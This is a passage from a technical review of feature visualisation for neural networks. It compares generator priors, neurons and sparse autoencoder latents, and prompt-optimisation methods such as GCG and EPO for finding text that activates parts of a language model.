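| High activations and random others | 65.9% | 68.4% | 69.6% |
| Generated pairs | 67.2% | 60.5% | 65.2% |

Generated pairs helped only with faces, and even there they did worse than random images when Qwen3-VL wrote the descriptions (64.7% against 66.9%). Meissen and colleagues point out that a generator can remove glasses from a face without changing the rest, but it is unclear what a satellite image of open water should show without the water. Differences in generator quality may also have contributed, since the tissue samples came from a different generator.

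### What the generator adds

Suppose a unit responds only to fur texture, so f(x) = x₁, and let x₂ stand for the rest of the dog. In the generator's training photographs, fur always appeared with a dog, so the generator learned G(z) = (z, z). Adjusting z to increase the unit's response then raises x₂ as much as x₁, and the result is a convincing dog. A unit that responds only to the dog's shape, with f(x) = x₂, would produce the same picture. We can tell the two units apart by changing one feature of the picture and measuring the response again, but not by studying the picture more closely.

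In 2016, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues kept the same generator but changed the target network. They used three networks, each trained on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered ones. The altered photographs were cut into quarters and rearranged for one network, had their colour channels swapped for another, and were blurred for the third. The generator produced normal objects for the ordinary classes and cut-up, miscoloured or blurred ones for the altered classes. In another test, they moved the few photographs that show a complete school bus into a separate class and retrained the classifier. Searching for the new class produced complete buses with wheels and windows, while searching for the old one still produced partial views.

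This is strong evidence that their generator did not impose whole objects or natural colours on every target. The same may not be true of Stable Diffusion, which produces more realistic pictures and was probably trained on few images of dogs cut into quarters. The most similar tests with diffusion models use planted biases. Pennisi and colleagues trained an age classifier on faces in which each age group had one ethnicity, and the generated faces showed those ethnicities.

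Carnemolla and colleagues compared two classifiers, one trained on data with too many men among people in their twenties and one trained on balanced data. A language model wrote a report on the pictures generated for each. For the biased classifier, it first criticised skin tones and idealised features, which the researchers had not planted as biases, and then mentioned only a "slight focus" on men. The unplanted biases may come from Stable Diffusion, which generated the pictures. But Stable Diffusion also generated the balanced classifier's pictures, and the language model reported no significant bias there, so the classifier must matter as well, unless the two reports differ by chance.

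The strictest control uses an untrained network as the target, as already suggested for concept backpropagation. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues came closest to this by visualising CaffeNet every 10,000 steps during training. The pictures were blurry at first and became clearer as accuracy rose, which the generator alone could not explain.

A second option is to keep the target and change the generator. For the class "bee", the 2016 generator produces a bee, while the one built by Pennisi and colleagues produces flowers. They argue that the 2016 generator therefore hides the classifier's biases, and they attribute this to its training data. But that data includes daisies, and the same generator could produce ballrooms and prison cells, which were not in the data. The bee might instead activate the classifier more than the flowers do, and running the classifier on both pictures would settle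 this. Agreement between generators is reassuring only if their training data differ. If only dogs have fur in both training sets, both generators will produce a dog even for a target that detects only fur.

The third option is to change the picture and measure the target again. In the fur example, setting x₂ to zero leaves f unchanged, and setting x₁ to zero removes the response. Parekh and colleagues came close to this by switching off the concepts that mattered most to a prediction, redrawing the photograph and classifying it again. The median probability of the predicted class fell by 0.25 for birds and 0.16 for cars. Switching off the same number of random concepts lowered it by less than 0.04. Gu and colleagues fed their altered pictures back into the vision model. Whole-image latents had moved in the intended direction in 87.0% of cases, but patch latents had done so in only 64.4%,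 so many of the patch pictures don't show what they are meant to.

Carnemolla and colleagues instead added the most important visual cue from each report to the prompt, next to the class name. This raised the share of correctly classified pictures from 65% to 81%. Twenty of the 30 classes improved and three got worse, including "rifle", where the cue was people in dark clothing. They conclude that the cues reflect what the classifier uses. But the largest gains include "puck", from 0% to 79%, and "space bar", from 6% to 57%, and both names are ambiguous. Without a cue, Stable Diffusion may have drawn a bar in outer space for "space bar". The cue could then have helped by making Stable Diffusion draw the right object, whether or not the classifier uses that cue. Testing prompts with the cue but without the class name would separate these explanations.

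Their other two checks don't show how much the generator contributes to the results. Starting the search for "tiger" from the word "lion", and other classes from similarly misleading words, hardly changed the scores (76.8% against 75.4%), and repeated sets of 100 pictures gave similar results. The outcome is therefore stable, but it would also be stable if the generator always added the same background.

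A simple way to test the texture objection would be to cut the finished picture into tiles, shuffle them and measure the target's activation again. Shuffling also creates new edges, so real photographs that activate the target should be shuffled too, for comparison. If the activation stays high in both cases, the target doesn't need the dog's shape, and the whole dog came from the generator.

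## Choosing what to maximise: neurons, concept vectors or sparse autoencoder latents

Even a perfect prior can't produce a clear picture if the target responds to unrelated concepts. VITAL handled such polysemantic channels by grouping real patches before the search. Another option is to maximise a direction instead of a single neuron.

### How one neuron mixes two concepts

Suppose that a layer has two neurons, and that a picture contains a cat face of strength c and a car front of strength k. The layer's activations are

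a = c·(0.6, 0.8) + k·(0.8, −0.6).

The first neuron's activation is 0.6c + 0.8k, so it rises for both cats and cars. The directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) separate the two. The dot product of a with the first direction is (0.36 + 0.64)c + (0.48 − 0.48)k = c, and with the second it is k.

The image that maximises the first neuron depends on how the prior limits combinations of the two concepts. If c² + k² can't exceed 1, the maximum is at c = 0.6 and k = 0.8, a hybrid of cat and car with an activation of 1. If c + k can't exceed 1, perhaps because the two have to fit in the same space, the maximum is a car alone, with an activation of 0.8. This picture is clearer but more misleading, because it doesn't show that the neuron also responds to cats. Maximising the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives a cat alone under either limit.

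This layer has as many neurons as concepts, so it could have given each concept its own neuron. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes such cases from superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using nearly perpendicular directions. For example, a layer with two neurons could represent three concepts along directions 120 degrees apart:

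v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

If only the second concept is present, with strength 2, the dot products with the three directions are −1, 2 and −1. Setting negative values to zero gives the correct strengths, 0, 2 and 0. But if the first two concepts are both present with strength 1, this method gives 0.5 for each. Separating concepts in superposition therefore works best when few of them occur together.

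### Finding directions without labels

A probe needs labelled examples, so it finds only concepts that someone has already thought of. CRAFT, the method behind the concepts on the LENS Project website, finds concepts in unlabelled crops of photographs of one class. Fel treats this as dictionary learning, which means finding a set of vectors that can be combined to rebuild the activations.

CRAFT puts the activations of the crops into a matrix A, with one row per crop, and looks for two smaller non-negative matrices, U and W, that minimise ‖A − UW‖². The rows of W are the concept vectors, and U records how much of each concept is in each crop. Suppose three crops produce the activations (3, 1, 0), (0, 1, 2) and (3, 2, 2) in a layer of three neurons. The first two activations can serve as concept vectors, and the third crop contains one unit of each concept. The factorisation separates the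 two concepts even though the middle neuron responds to both.

To visualise a concept, a researcher can maximise the dot product a·w, where w is the concept's vector. For w = (3, 1, 0), the first crop scores 10 and the second scores 1. The second crop still scores above zero because both concepts use the middle neuron, so a little of the wrong concept can appear in the image. CRAFT also estimates how much each concept matters to the class, which helps researchers decide what is worth visualising.

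A sparse autoencoder learns a much larger dictionary for all inputs at once. In its basic form, it computes the latents z and the rebuilt activations â as

z = ReLU(Ea + b), â = Dz + b′,

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts E, D, b and b′ to reduce ‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The example with three directions is a tiny sparse autoencoder, with v₁, v₂ and v₃ as the rows of E and the columns of D.

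The target is then a single latent zᵢ, and the gradient passes through the encoder before it reaches the image model. If the latent is off at the start of the search, small changes to the image usually leave it at zero, so its gradient is zero too. Neurons can have the same problem, but latents are off for most images by design. The search can avoid the zero gradient by maximising the value before the ReLU, or by starting from an image that already activates the latent.

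### Several images for one target

A single image may still show only part of what a target responds to. Diversity terms address this by generating several images together and penalising similarity between them:

maximise Σᵢ f(xᵢ) − γ Σᵢ<ⱼ s(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Olah and colleagues used such a term on what appeared to be a dog-head detector. To measure the similarity s between images, they recorded which channels in a layer of the network were active in the same places for each image, then compared these records.

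For the first neuron, with c + k limited to 1, two pictures of cars have a total activation of 1.6, while one picture of a car and one of a cat have a total of 1.4. If s is 1 for two cars and 0 for a car and a cat, any γ above 0.2 makes the second pair score higher, so the cat appears.

If the diversity term is too strong, the search adds things unrelated to the target. With γ = 1, adding a second car to the car and the cat would change the total by 0.8 − 1, or −0.2. An unrelated picture that doesn't activate the neuron would change it by 0, so the search would choose that picture instead. Olah and colleagues saw something similar when their diversity term made stray details such as eyes appear. Researchers should therefore check each image's own activation, since a low value suggests that the diversity term produced the image.

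### One concept in several models

Neuron 25 of one network has no counterpart in another, so it is hard to compare the images that maximise neurons in different models. In 2025, Thasarathan and colleagues introduced universal sparse autoencoders, which give several vision models one shared list of latents. Each model has its own encoder and decoder. During training, one model's encoder computes the latents for an image, and each model's decoder learns to reconstruct that model's activations from them. A researcher can then maximise the same latent in each model and compare the resulting images.

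If the images for one model show whole wheels and those for another show only spokes, the models may detect the same concept by different cues. The difference can also come from the search, which works better on some architectures than on others. Because the training favours concepts that help to rebuild several models' activations, the method is less suited to finding what only one model has learned.

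### Latents inside Stable Diffusion

Szokalski and Modrzejewski compared raw channels with sparse autoencoder latents in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*. They studied an attention layer in a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on pictures in many artistic styles, using an existing sparse autoencoder for that layer. They call their method latent visualisation by optimisation.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 1,000 time steps, and higher steps have more noise. A latent can play different roles at different steps. Szokalski and Modrzejewski ran the model on its training pictures, recorded the 20 most active latents at each step and counted how often each one appeared. They then visualised a latent separately at up to three steps where its count peaked, and did the same for raw channels.

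The search changed the compressed code that Stable Diffusion's decoder turns into an image. Searching over pixels would have taken about ten times as long and added more checkerboard patterns. Each search ran for 100 steps and took about a minute.

#### Re-noising, the starting image and the penalties

At an intermediate time step, the model expects a mixture of picture and noise. Before each pass through the model, the method therefore replaces the code z with

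√ᾱ·z + √(1 − ᾱ)·ε,

where ε is fresh random noise and ᾱ depends on the time step. If ᾱ is 0.36, the code is multiplied by 0.6 and the noise by 0.8. Without this, the model would receive a clean picture at a step where it normally sees a noisy one. In practice, re-noising improved some images and made others worse, so Szokalski and Modrzejewski tried both versions for each target and reported the better one.

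The starting image is a picture that Stable Diffusion generates while the layer is steered along the latent's column in the decoder matrix D. The steering strength is the latent's highest activation in the training data times a constant, 500 for latents and 50 for raw channels. The picture is then converted back into a code, and the search starts from that code.

Optimisation for both raw channels and latents used random shifts, rotations and rescaling, a filter that weakens high frequencies in the gradient, and a penalty that keeps the code within the decoder's usual range of −3 to 3. The penalty averages the squared excess beyond this range, so a value of 5 contributes 4 and a value of 2 contributes nothing. Raw channels worked better with an added smoothness penalty and a blurred gradient. Latents worked better without these but with a penalty of |mean(z)| + |std(z) − 1|, which keeps the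 mean of the code z near 0 and its standard deviation near 1.

#### What the images showed

| Target | Generated images | Highest activation | Activation in normal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw channel 25 | Mixed eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur | 14.3 | 3–5 |
| Raw channel 1214 | Butterfly shapes at one time step, noise at two | 11.7 | 2.5–3.5 |
| Latent 9984 | Diagonal strokes at all three time steps | 10.6 | Maximum of 3–4 |
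| Latent 10331 | A human figure at two time steps, a plain image at one | 6.7 | Not given |

The real pictures that activated latent 9984 had no object or texture in common, and Szokalski and Modrzejewski noticed their shared diagonal composition only with the help of the generated images. For latent 10331, the real pictures also showed human figures, in various styles. Maximising other latents produced images of roses, cables and waterfall foam.

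The results suggest that latents can make better targets, but the comparison has several weaknesses. Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged all the images by eye, knowing which kind of target each one came from. They chose the settings by looking at the first 30 raw channels and the first 30 latents, then used different settings for channels and latents. Latents 9984 and 10331 are not among those 30, and the paper doesn't explain how they were chosen. A fairer comparison would use randomly chosen targets and ask people who don't know the target to describe the images.

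Without the steered start, every channel and latent in the calibration test gave noise, so the search cannot find these concepts by itself. One raw channel seemed to show a house, but the same house appeared for unrelated channels that shared its random seed. For latents 9984 and 10331, however, steering alone produced mostly uniform grey pictures without clear diagonals or figures, so the search must have added those features.

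It's less clear that the diagonals are specific to latent 9984. Latent 15 also gave diagonal strokes, in green, during calibration. Both latents may respond to diagonals, or the method may tend to draw them. Starting the search for latent 9984 from images steered towards other latents would help to settle this, as would measuring latent 9984's response to the strokes drawn for latent 15.

The size of the activations doesn't favour the latents either. Szokalski and Modrzejewski argue that the raw channels reached adversarial maxima because their activations rose far above the normal range. But latent 9984 reached about 2.7 times its normal maximum, close to the 2.9 times for channel 25, so by that standard its diagonal strokes could be adversarial too.

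It is also unclear whether channel 25 is polysemantic. Its top real pictures all showed animals, including dogs, cats and bears. These could count as several concepts or one broad concept, and the same question has come up in recent work on neurons.

### Evidence that neurons are cleaner than they looked

Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because individual neurons seemed too hard to study, since each appeared to respond to several unrelated things. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) still starts from this view. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had misread its early evidence, including work Cammarata had helped produce.

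Much of that evidence came from GoogLeNet (InceptionV1). Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Smaller networks had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. Under superposition, a network short of neurons would instead be expected to combine unrelated things in the same neuron.

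Cammarata also examined Qwen3-32B, a language model whose neurons can have positive or negative activations, and counted each neuron's two signs separately. In preliminary audits, about 90% of these signed units had one main function, 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Many apparent mixtures seem to arise because a neuron's function gradually expands during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

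These percentages depend on how weak an activation still counts and on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. The retrained GoogLeNet is also a different network, so its clear neurons don't make the original's any easier to visualise. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks one neuron responds to both cats and cars because both contain a V shape. Showing the neuron a plain V would be a simple test. In the same article, Chris Potts of Stanford University criticises the essay as little more than a hunch.

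*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence from another Qwen model. The researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations among the model's expert neurons, which are active only for some inputs, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or a clearly dominant one. An AI judge that read a neuron's description could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text is rarely about the same subject as the activating passages.

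In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 models. Larger models needed more neurons for each token (a word or part of one), but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Explaining one prediction could therefore require a great many generated inputs, even if every neuron had a clear meaning. The study did not test whether each neuron has only one function.

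#### What a neuron adds to the model

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what activates the neurons in a transformer's feed-forward layers and what those neurons contribute. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, the running total that later layers take as input. Shone and Dunlap interpreted these vectors and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

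One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. Searching for text that activates it might return passages about scripture and computer security, which would make the neuron look polysemantic. These passages would accurately show what activates the neuron, but they would miss the simpler description of its effect, which is to promote "John" in both cases.

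The same neuron has this effect through its negative activations, so finding the relevant inputs would require minimising its activation rather than maximising it. Cammarata's separate counts for positive and negative activations are another reason to search in both directions before deciding what a neuron represents.

### What this means for choosing a target

The studies disagree less than they appear to, because they examine different parts of networks. The language-model findings of Cammarata and of Shone and Dunlap concern neurons in feed-forward layers, whereas Szokalski and Modrzejewski used the channels of an attention layer. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream but not among feed-forward neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Ghiasi and colleagues obtained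 clearer images from the feed-forward layers of a vision transformer, which fits this view.

Single neurons are therefore a sensible place to start for a feed-forward layer. They need no extra training, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that they are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder latents in language models. The case for latents or other learned directions is stronger for attention layers and the residual stream.

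The evidence from image models is less favourable to neurons. Latents did better than neurons in the blind comparison of vision transformers described earlier. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that neurons in AlexNet, an older image classifier, give poorer explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The most useful test here would compare images generated for neurons with images generated for latents in the same feed-forward layer, but none of the 2026 neuron studies does this.

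A researcher who already has a concept in mind may do better with a probe. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that classifiers trained on labelled examples usually detected harmful text better than selected neurons did. But the ResNet50 probes showed that good detection doesn't guarantee a faithful image.

The meaning of any of these targets may change with its strength. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that made a language model perform four different tasks when added at four different strengths. This result is about the effects of adding a direction, not the inputs that activate it, but it is a reason to be cautious about images that push a target to three times its normal level. Researchers could avoid such extremes by searching for an activation within the normal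 range, as concept backpropagation does when it aims for a chosen probe output.

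## Searching for text that activates part of a language model

The prompt searches described so far produced a picture for an image classifier. A language model takes the text itself as input, and text cannot change gradually. A pixel can turn from green to red in many small steps, but Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) point out in *What does BERT dream of?* that there are no steps between the words "green" and "red".

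### Tokens and embeddings

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers learned in training, and the later layers compute with these lists. If M is a matrix whose rows are the embeddings of all the tokens in the vocabulary, and x is a list with a 1 in one token's place and 0 everywhere else, that token's embedding is the product xM.

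Embeddings are continuous, so gradient ascent works on them as it does on pixels, but the result is hard to turn back into text. Suppose that each embedding is a single number and that the vocabulary has three tokens, at 0, 1 and 3. The target is 4 at the first token and 1 at the other two, but it rises to 10 at 2, where there is no token. Gradient ascent that starts near 2 ends there. The nearest tokens, at 1 and 3, both give only 1, and the best token, at 0, is further away. Like pixel noise, an input of 2 never appeared in the model's training.

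Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, measured how far the results of such a search are from real words. They used Imaginet, a small network trained on 566,435 image captions. Half of the network predicts the next word, and the other half predicts what the picture looks like. The cosine between an optimised embedding and that of the nearest real word averaged 0.24, which corresponds to an angle of 76 degrees, not far from perpendicular. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) later searched BERT's embedding space without requiring the results to be real words.

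### Mixtures of words

Poerner and colleagues got better results by searching over mixtures of words. They replaced the single 1 in x with probabilities p that add up to one, so that the input could be, say, 60% "cat" and 40% "dog". Real text contains no such mixtures, so the search has to end with nearly all the weight on one word. The Gumbel-softmax trick, which DEXTER also uses, does this by computing

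p′ = softmax( (log p + g) / τ ),

where g is random noise and τ is a temperature that falls during the search. Without the noise, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 stay the same at τ = 1 but become 0.98 and 0.02 at τ = 0.1. The noise gives less likely words an occasional chance.

For 160 randomly chosen output neurons, this search found five-word phrases with higher activations than the best phrases in existing text. For the neuron that predicts the word "race", the best existing phrase was "finish line at a horse", with an activation of 9.45. The search found "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they", with an activation of 13.32. (The misspelling comes from Imaginet's vocabulary.) Unlike the existing phrase, the generated one shows that the neuron also responds to motorbikes.

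The method was unreliable on BERT, a much more complex model. Bäuerle and Wexler started each search from one of the ten sentences in a large corpus that activated the neuron most, but many searches ended with a lower activation than they started with. In one test, the search could change only one word, and the best choice was "hands". The search gave "hands" a very low weight early on, and by the time the temperature had fallen, it could choose only among the fragments "pile", "gas" and "gles", none of which activated the neuron much. Another neuron responded strongly to "for" but hardly at all to the tokens with the most similar embeddings, so the gradient near "for" might not point towards it.

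Bäuerle and Wexler were more successful at recovering a sentence from all the activations of a layer, especially an early one. This suggests that the procedure itself was sound. The activations of a whole layer constrain every word in the sentence, while a single neuron may depend on just one.

### Using the gradient to suggest replacements

Later methods keep real tokens throughout and use the gradient only to suggest replacements. If the current token has the embedding e and a candidate w has the embedding e_w, replacing one with the other changes the target f by approximately

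(e_w − e)·∇f,

where ∇f is the gradient for that position's embedding. One backward pass gives the gradients for all positions, and a dot product then gives an estimate for every token in the vocabulary. As with the chess pieces, the estimates are rough because a replacement is a jump. The method therefore tests the most promising candidates by running the model on each one.

For example, suppose a token has the embedding (0, 0) and a gradient of (3, 4). Candidates at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) have estimated changes of 3, 4 and −3, so the first two go on the shortlist. Running the model might show that the first raises the target by 2 and the second lowers it by 1. The search then keeps the first, even though its estimated change was smaller.

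In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used this procedure to find out what language models know without training them further. They searched for a few tokens that, placed after a film review, would lead a model to fill in a blank with a positive or negative word to match the review. With the best tokens, "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", RoBERTa (a model similar to BERT) classified 91.4% of test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a prompt written by hand.

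Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, shortlists replacement tokens for each position in the prompt. It then runs the model on a random sample of these replacements, keeps the best resulting prompt, and repeats. GCG uses a shortlist because a 12-token prompt with a vocabulary of 50,000 has 600,000 possible single-token replacements, far too many to test at every step.

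Cardoso and colleagues tested how informative the shortlist is by using GCG to activate sparse autoencoder latents in Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. Tokens near the top of the ranking were hardly more likely to improve the prompt than lower ones, although the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top. For difficult latents, repeated runs from the same prompt typically ended with activations that differed by 20% of the highest value in the dataset examples. In 62% of comparisons, starting from text written by the model gave a better result than starting from random tokens.

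GCG does not optimise for readability, so it usually produces a jumble of word fragments, punctuation and different scripts, much as unconstrained image search produces noise. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, found that optimised prompts consist mainly of punctuation and nouns that are relatively rare in the training data. They could distinguish these prompts from natural text using a small subset of the model's activations. If the model processes such a prompt differently from ordinary text, the prompt may be a poor guide to what the target does in normal use.

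### Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, added a penalty for unnatural text. For a prompt t, they maximise

L_λ(t) = f(t) − λH(t),

where H is the prompt's cross-entropy. To compute H, a language model predicts each token from the ones before it, and H is the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens that actually follow. If every token had a probability of 1/100, H would be ln 100, or 4.6. Perplexity, another common measure of fluency, is e^H, which is 100 in this case.

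The best value of λ varies from target to target, and nobody knows it in advance. Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO), the method that Thompson and colleagues developed, therefore uses eight values at once, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10:

1. Start with eight prompts of 12 random tokens each.
2. Compute the gradient of the objective for each prompt and shortlist 512 tokens at every position.
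3. Make 32 copies of each prompt, and in each copy replace one token with a random choice from the shortlist for its position.
4. Run the model on all 256 copies. For each value of λ, keep the copy with the highest L_λ. One copy can win for several values.
5. Return to step 2, for 300 rounds in total. Every 30 rounds, draw a random λ between 0.667 and 6, keep only the prompt that is best for it, and discard the others.

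The restarts in step 5 make the results worse at first, but within ten rounds the new prompts are usually better than the old ones at every level of fluency. A full run tests 76,800 prompts and takes about 200 seconds on one graphics processor. It produces a range of prompts, from fairly natural ones with modest activations to gibberish with very high ones.

In one experiment, Thompson and colleagues searched for prompts after which the model would predict "dog". The target was the logit for "dog" minus the highest logit for any other token, and they rejected every prompt that contained "dog", because otherwise the search often just repeated the word. Two of the resulting prompts show how λ decides between them:

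| Prompt | Target | Perplexity | Cross-entropy | L at λ = 1 | L at λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "canine not running is shown by 1. >The" | 3.24 | 207.67 | 5.34 | −2.10 | −28.78 |
| "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your" | 0.97 | 91.08 | 4.51 | −3.54 | −26.10 |

The first prompt's target value is 2.27 higher, but its cross-entropy is also 0.824 higher. The two prompts score equally when 0.824λ = 2.27, or λ ≈ 2.75. The "canine" prompt scores higher below this value, and the more fluent one scores higher above it. A third prompt, with "rile" in place of "startle", has a target value of 1.13 and a perplexity of 93.97. It scores higher than both of the others for λ between about 2.7 and 5.1, so as λ increases, the best of the three changes from the "canine" prompt to the "rile" prompt and then to the most fluent one.

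### What EPO found in Pythia-12B

Thompson and colleagues ran these searches on Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters. To set a standard for fluency, they measured the cross-entropy of 12-token passages from the Pile, Pythia's training text. It averaged 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1, so they regarded anything below 6 as reasonably normal.

Neuron 5 in layer 10 responded to phrases that introduce examples. Across 60 runs with different random starts, EPO found "for example", "eg", "so if" and the Spanish "ejemplo", along with misspellings like "exmaple". Some prompts combined several of these, such as "ie example, if". The fluent text "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" gave an activation of 7.34. The highest activation, 10.16, came from a prompt that began "following column: Thedate*KKril%)" and ended in "example,".

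A single run could easily have missed the pattern, because the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 across runs, and from 0 to 8.6 among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5. The description also applies only to activations above 5, which almost always came from phrases about examples. Many unrelated prompts produced activations up to 5, so a researcher who looked only at the maxima would miss them and conclude that the neuron had one meaning.

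Even the prompts that most strongly activated neuron 1000 in layer 3 did not show clearly what it responds to. They contained words for components, like "nodal" and "modules", as well as numbered list items and the word "depending". EPO raised the activation above 4.6, the maximum among the dataset examples, so the optimisation had worked. The neuron may be polysemantic, in which case a better search would not make it easier to interpret.

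Thompson and colleagues also tested 50 random directions in the residual stream at each of seven layers. They compared EPO with scanning 100 million tokens of the Pile and with trying 1,024 random prompts. EPO reached the highest values when any prompt was acceptable. When they accepted only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the results were broadly similar and scanning did slightly better, so EPO's advantage came from unnatural text.

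This may understate what EPO can do for a neuron with a clear function, since a random direction probably has none. For the "example" neuron, EPO's prompts with a cross-entropy of about 4 had activations 1 to 1.5 higher than equally fluent dataset examples, even though those examples came from 500 million tokens.

### Dataset examples and generated prompts

Another weakness of scanning real text is that the same neuron can appear to respond to different patterns in different datasets. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the ten sentences that most activated each of 25 neurons in BERT's last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia passages described events and began with a date. Those from a collection of novels were about people handling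 documents, a business card and a walkie-talkie. Across four datasets, neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

Part of the explanation is that BERT's representations of the four datasets occupy different regions, which a linear classifier can tell apart. Within each region, similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to resemble one another, whatever that direction represents. Two annotators who did not know how the sentences were chosen both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences.

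A generated prompt can combine phrases that no dataset combines, and it does not depend on which sentences someone collected. Finding "exmaple" by scanning would take a very large dataset, and "ie example, if" might not occur even in one that large. But EPO's results depend on the random start, so one run is no more conclusive than a search of one dataset. The fluency penalty also favours text to which the scoring model assigns high probability, so the penalty itself can introduce patterns.

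Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem with an earlier Gemma model in *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization*. The model gave high probabilities to odd fragments such as "increa" and "maneu" at the start of a text, and many generated prompts began with these fragments, which had nothing to do with the latents. The researchers avoided them by putting the usual opening of a chat message before each prompt.

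Scanning takes less computing time than EPO when there are many targets, because EPO has to run separately for each one. At 200 seconds each, 10,000 neurons would take one processor 23 days. Shabalin and colleagues, whose version of EPO took about five minutes per latent, recommend EPO for examining individual latents during development. On GPT-2 Small, their first attempt found a mostly readable prompt about legalisation that activated a latent more than anything in about three million tokens of real text.

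### Longer words, longer prompts and local optima

EPO keeps the length of a prompt fixed during a run, although nothing in the algorithm requires this. A 12-token prompt cannot show that a target depends on something 50 tokens earlier. EPO also replaces one token at a time, which makes some improvements hard to reach. Suppose a useful word consists of two tokens, and inserting the whole word would raise the target by 3 without affecting fluency. If either token alone leaves the target unchanged and raises the cross-entropy by 0.5, inserting just one of them lowers the objective by 0.5 at λ = 1. The search can only reach the full word by first selecting a prompt with this lower score, and higher-scoring candidates are normally available.

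Thompson and colleagues suggested inserting and deleting tokens, and Thompson and Sklar added both operations in a later version. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) extended EPO with suggestions from a language model and with a second model that rewrites the text around the most active tokens.

ADAPT, the method of Cardoso and colleagues, addresses local optima by building its starting prompts from text to which the model assigns high probability. It extends many short sequences one token at a time, sometimes inserting a token in the middle, and keeps those with the highest activations. It then alternates between using the gradient and using the model's predictions to choose replacement tokens. ADAPT divides the prompts into several groups and keeps the best in each, so one early success cannot displace the rest.

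On 486 latents of Gemma 2 2B, ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG for 70.4% of latents, EPO for 78.6%, and BEAST for 84.0%. BEAST only adds likely tokens to the end of the prompt. GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of latents, partly because it ran six independent searches for each latent, whereas EPO's prompts tend to become variations of a single prompt. The comparison did not take fluency into account, which EPO was designed to improve.

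Cardoso and colleagues question whether making prompts fluent is worth the effort. Three raters scored prompts for 60 latents from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the dataset examples). Adding a fluency penalty to GCG made no significant difference to the ratings. Prompts that activated a latent more strongly tended to get higher ratings, and ADAPT's prompts got the highest. However, the raters could see an explanation of each latent and its dataset examples, so they only had to recognise a known pattern in gibberish, which is easier than discovering an unknown one. One of the raters also co-wrote the paper.

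Another option is to search for the target first and restore fluency afterwards. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues, 2026) does this for a different kind of target, the output of a model that predicts how hard a text is to translate. The search starts from a real sentence. A first phase makes the text harder to translate, with a penalty for bad grammar, and a second phase lowers its perplexity under another language model. The search keeps about 50 versions at a time, including some random ones to prevent it from converging too early, and leaves recently changed positions alone for two rounds.

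The average quality score of actual translations fell from 0.93 to 0.82, compared with 0.88 after simple paraphrasing, so the texts were harder to translate in practice as well as according to the model that predicts difficulty. People found them somewhat less natural than the paraphrases. One sentence about the Iraq Study Group became "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today." If the method were applied to a neuron, the second phase could undo the first because it optimizes only for fluency, so a researcher would need to measure the activation again at the end.

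### Training a model to write the text

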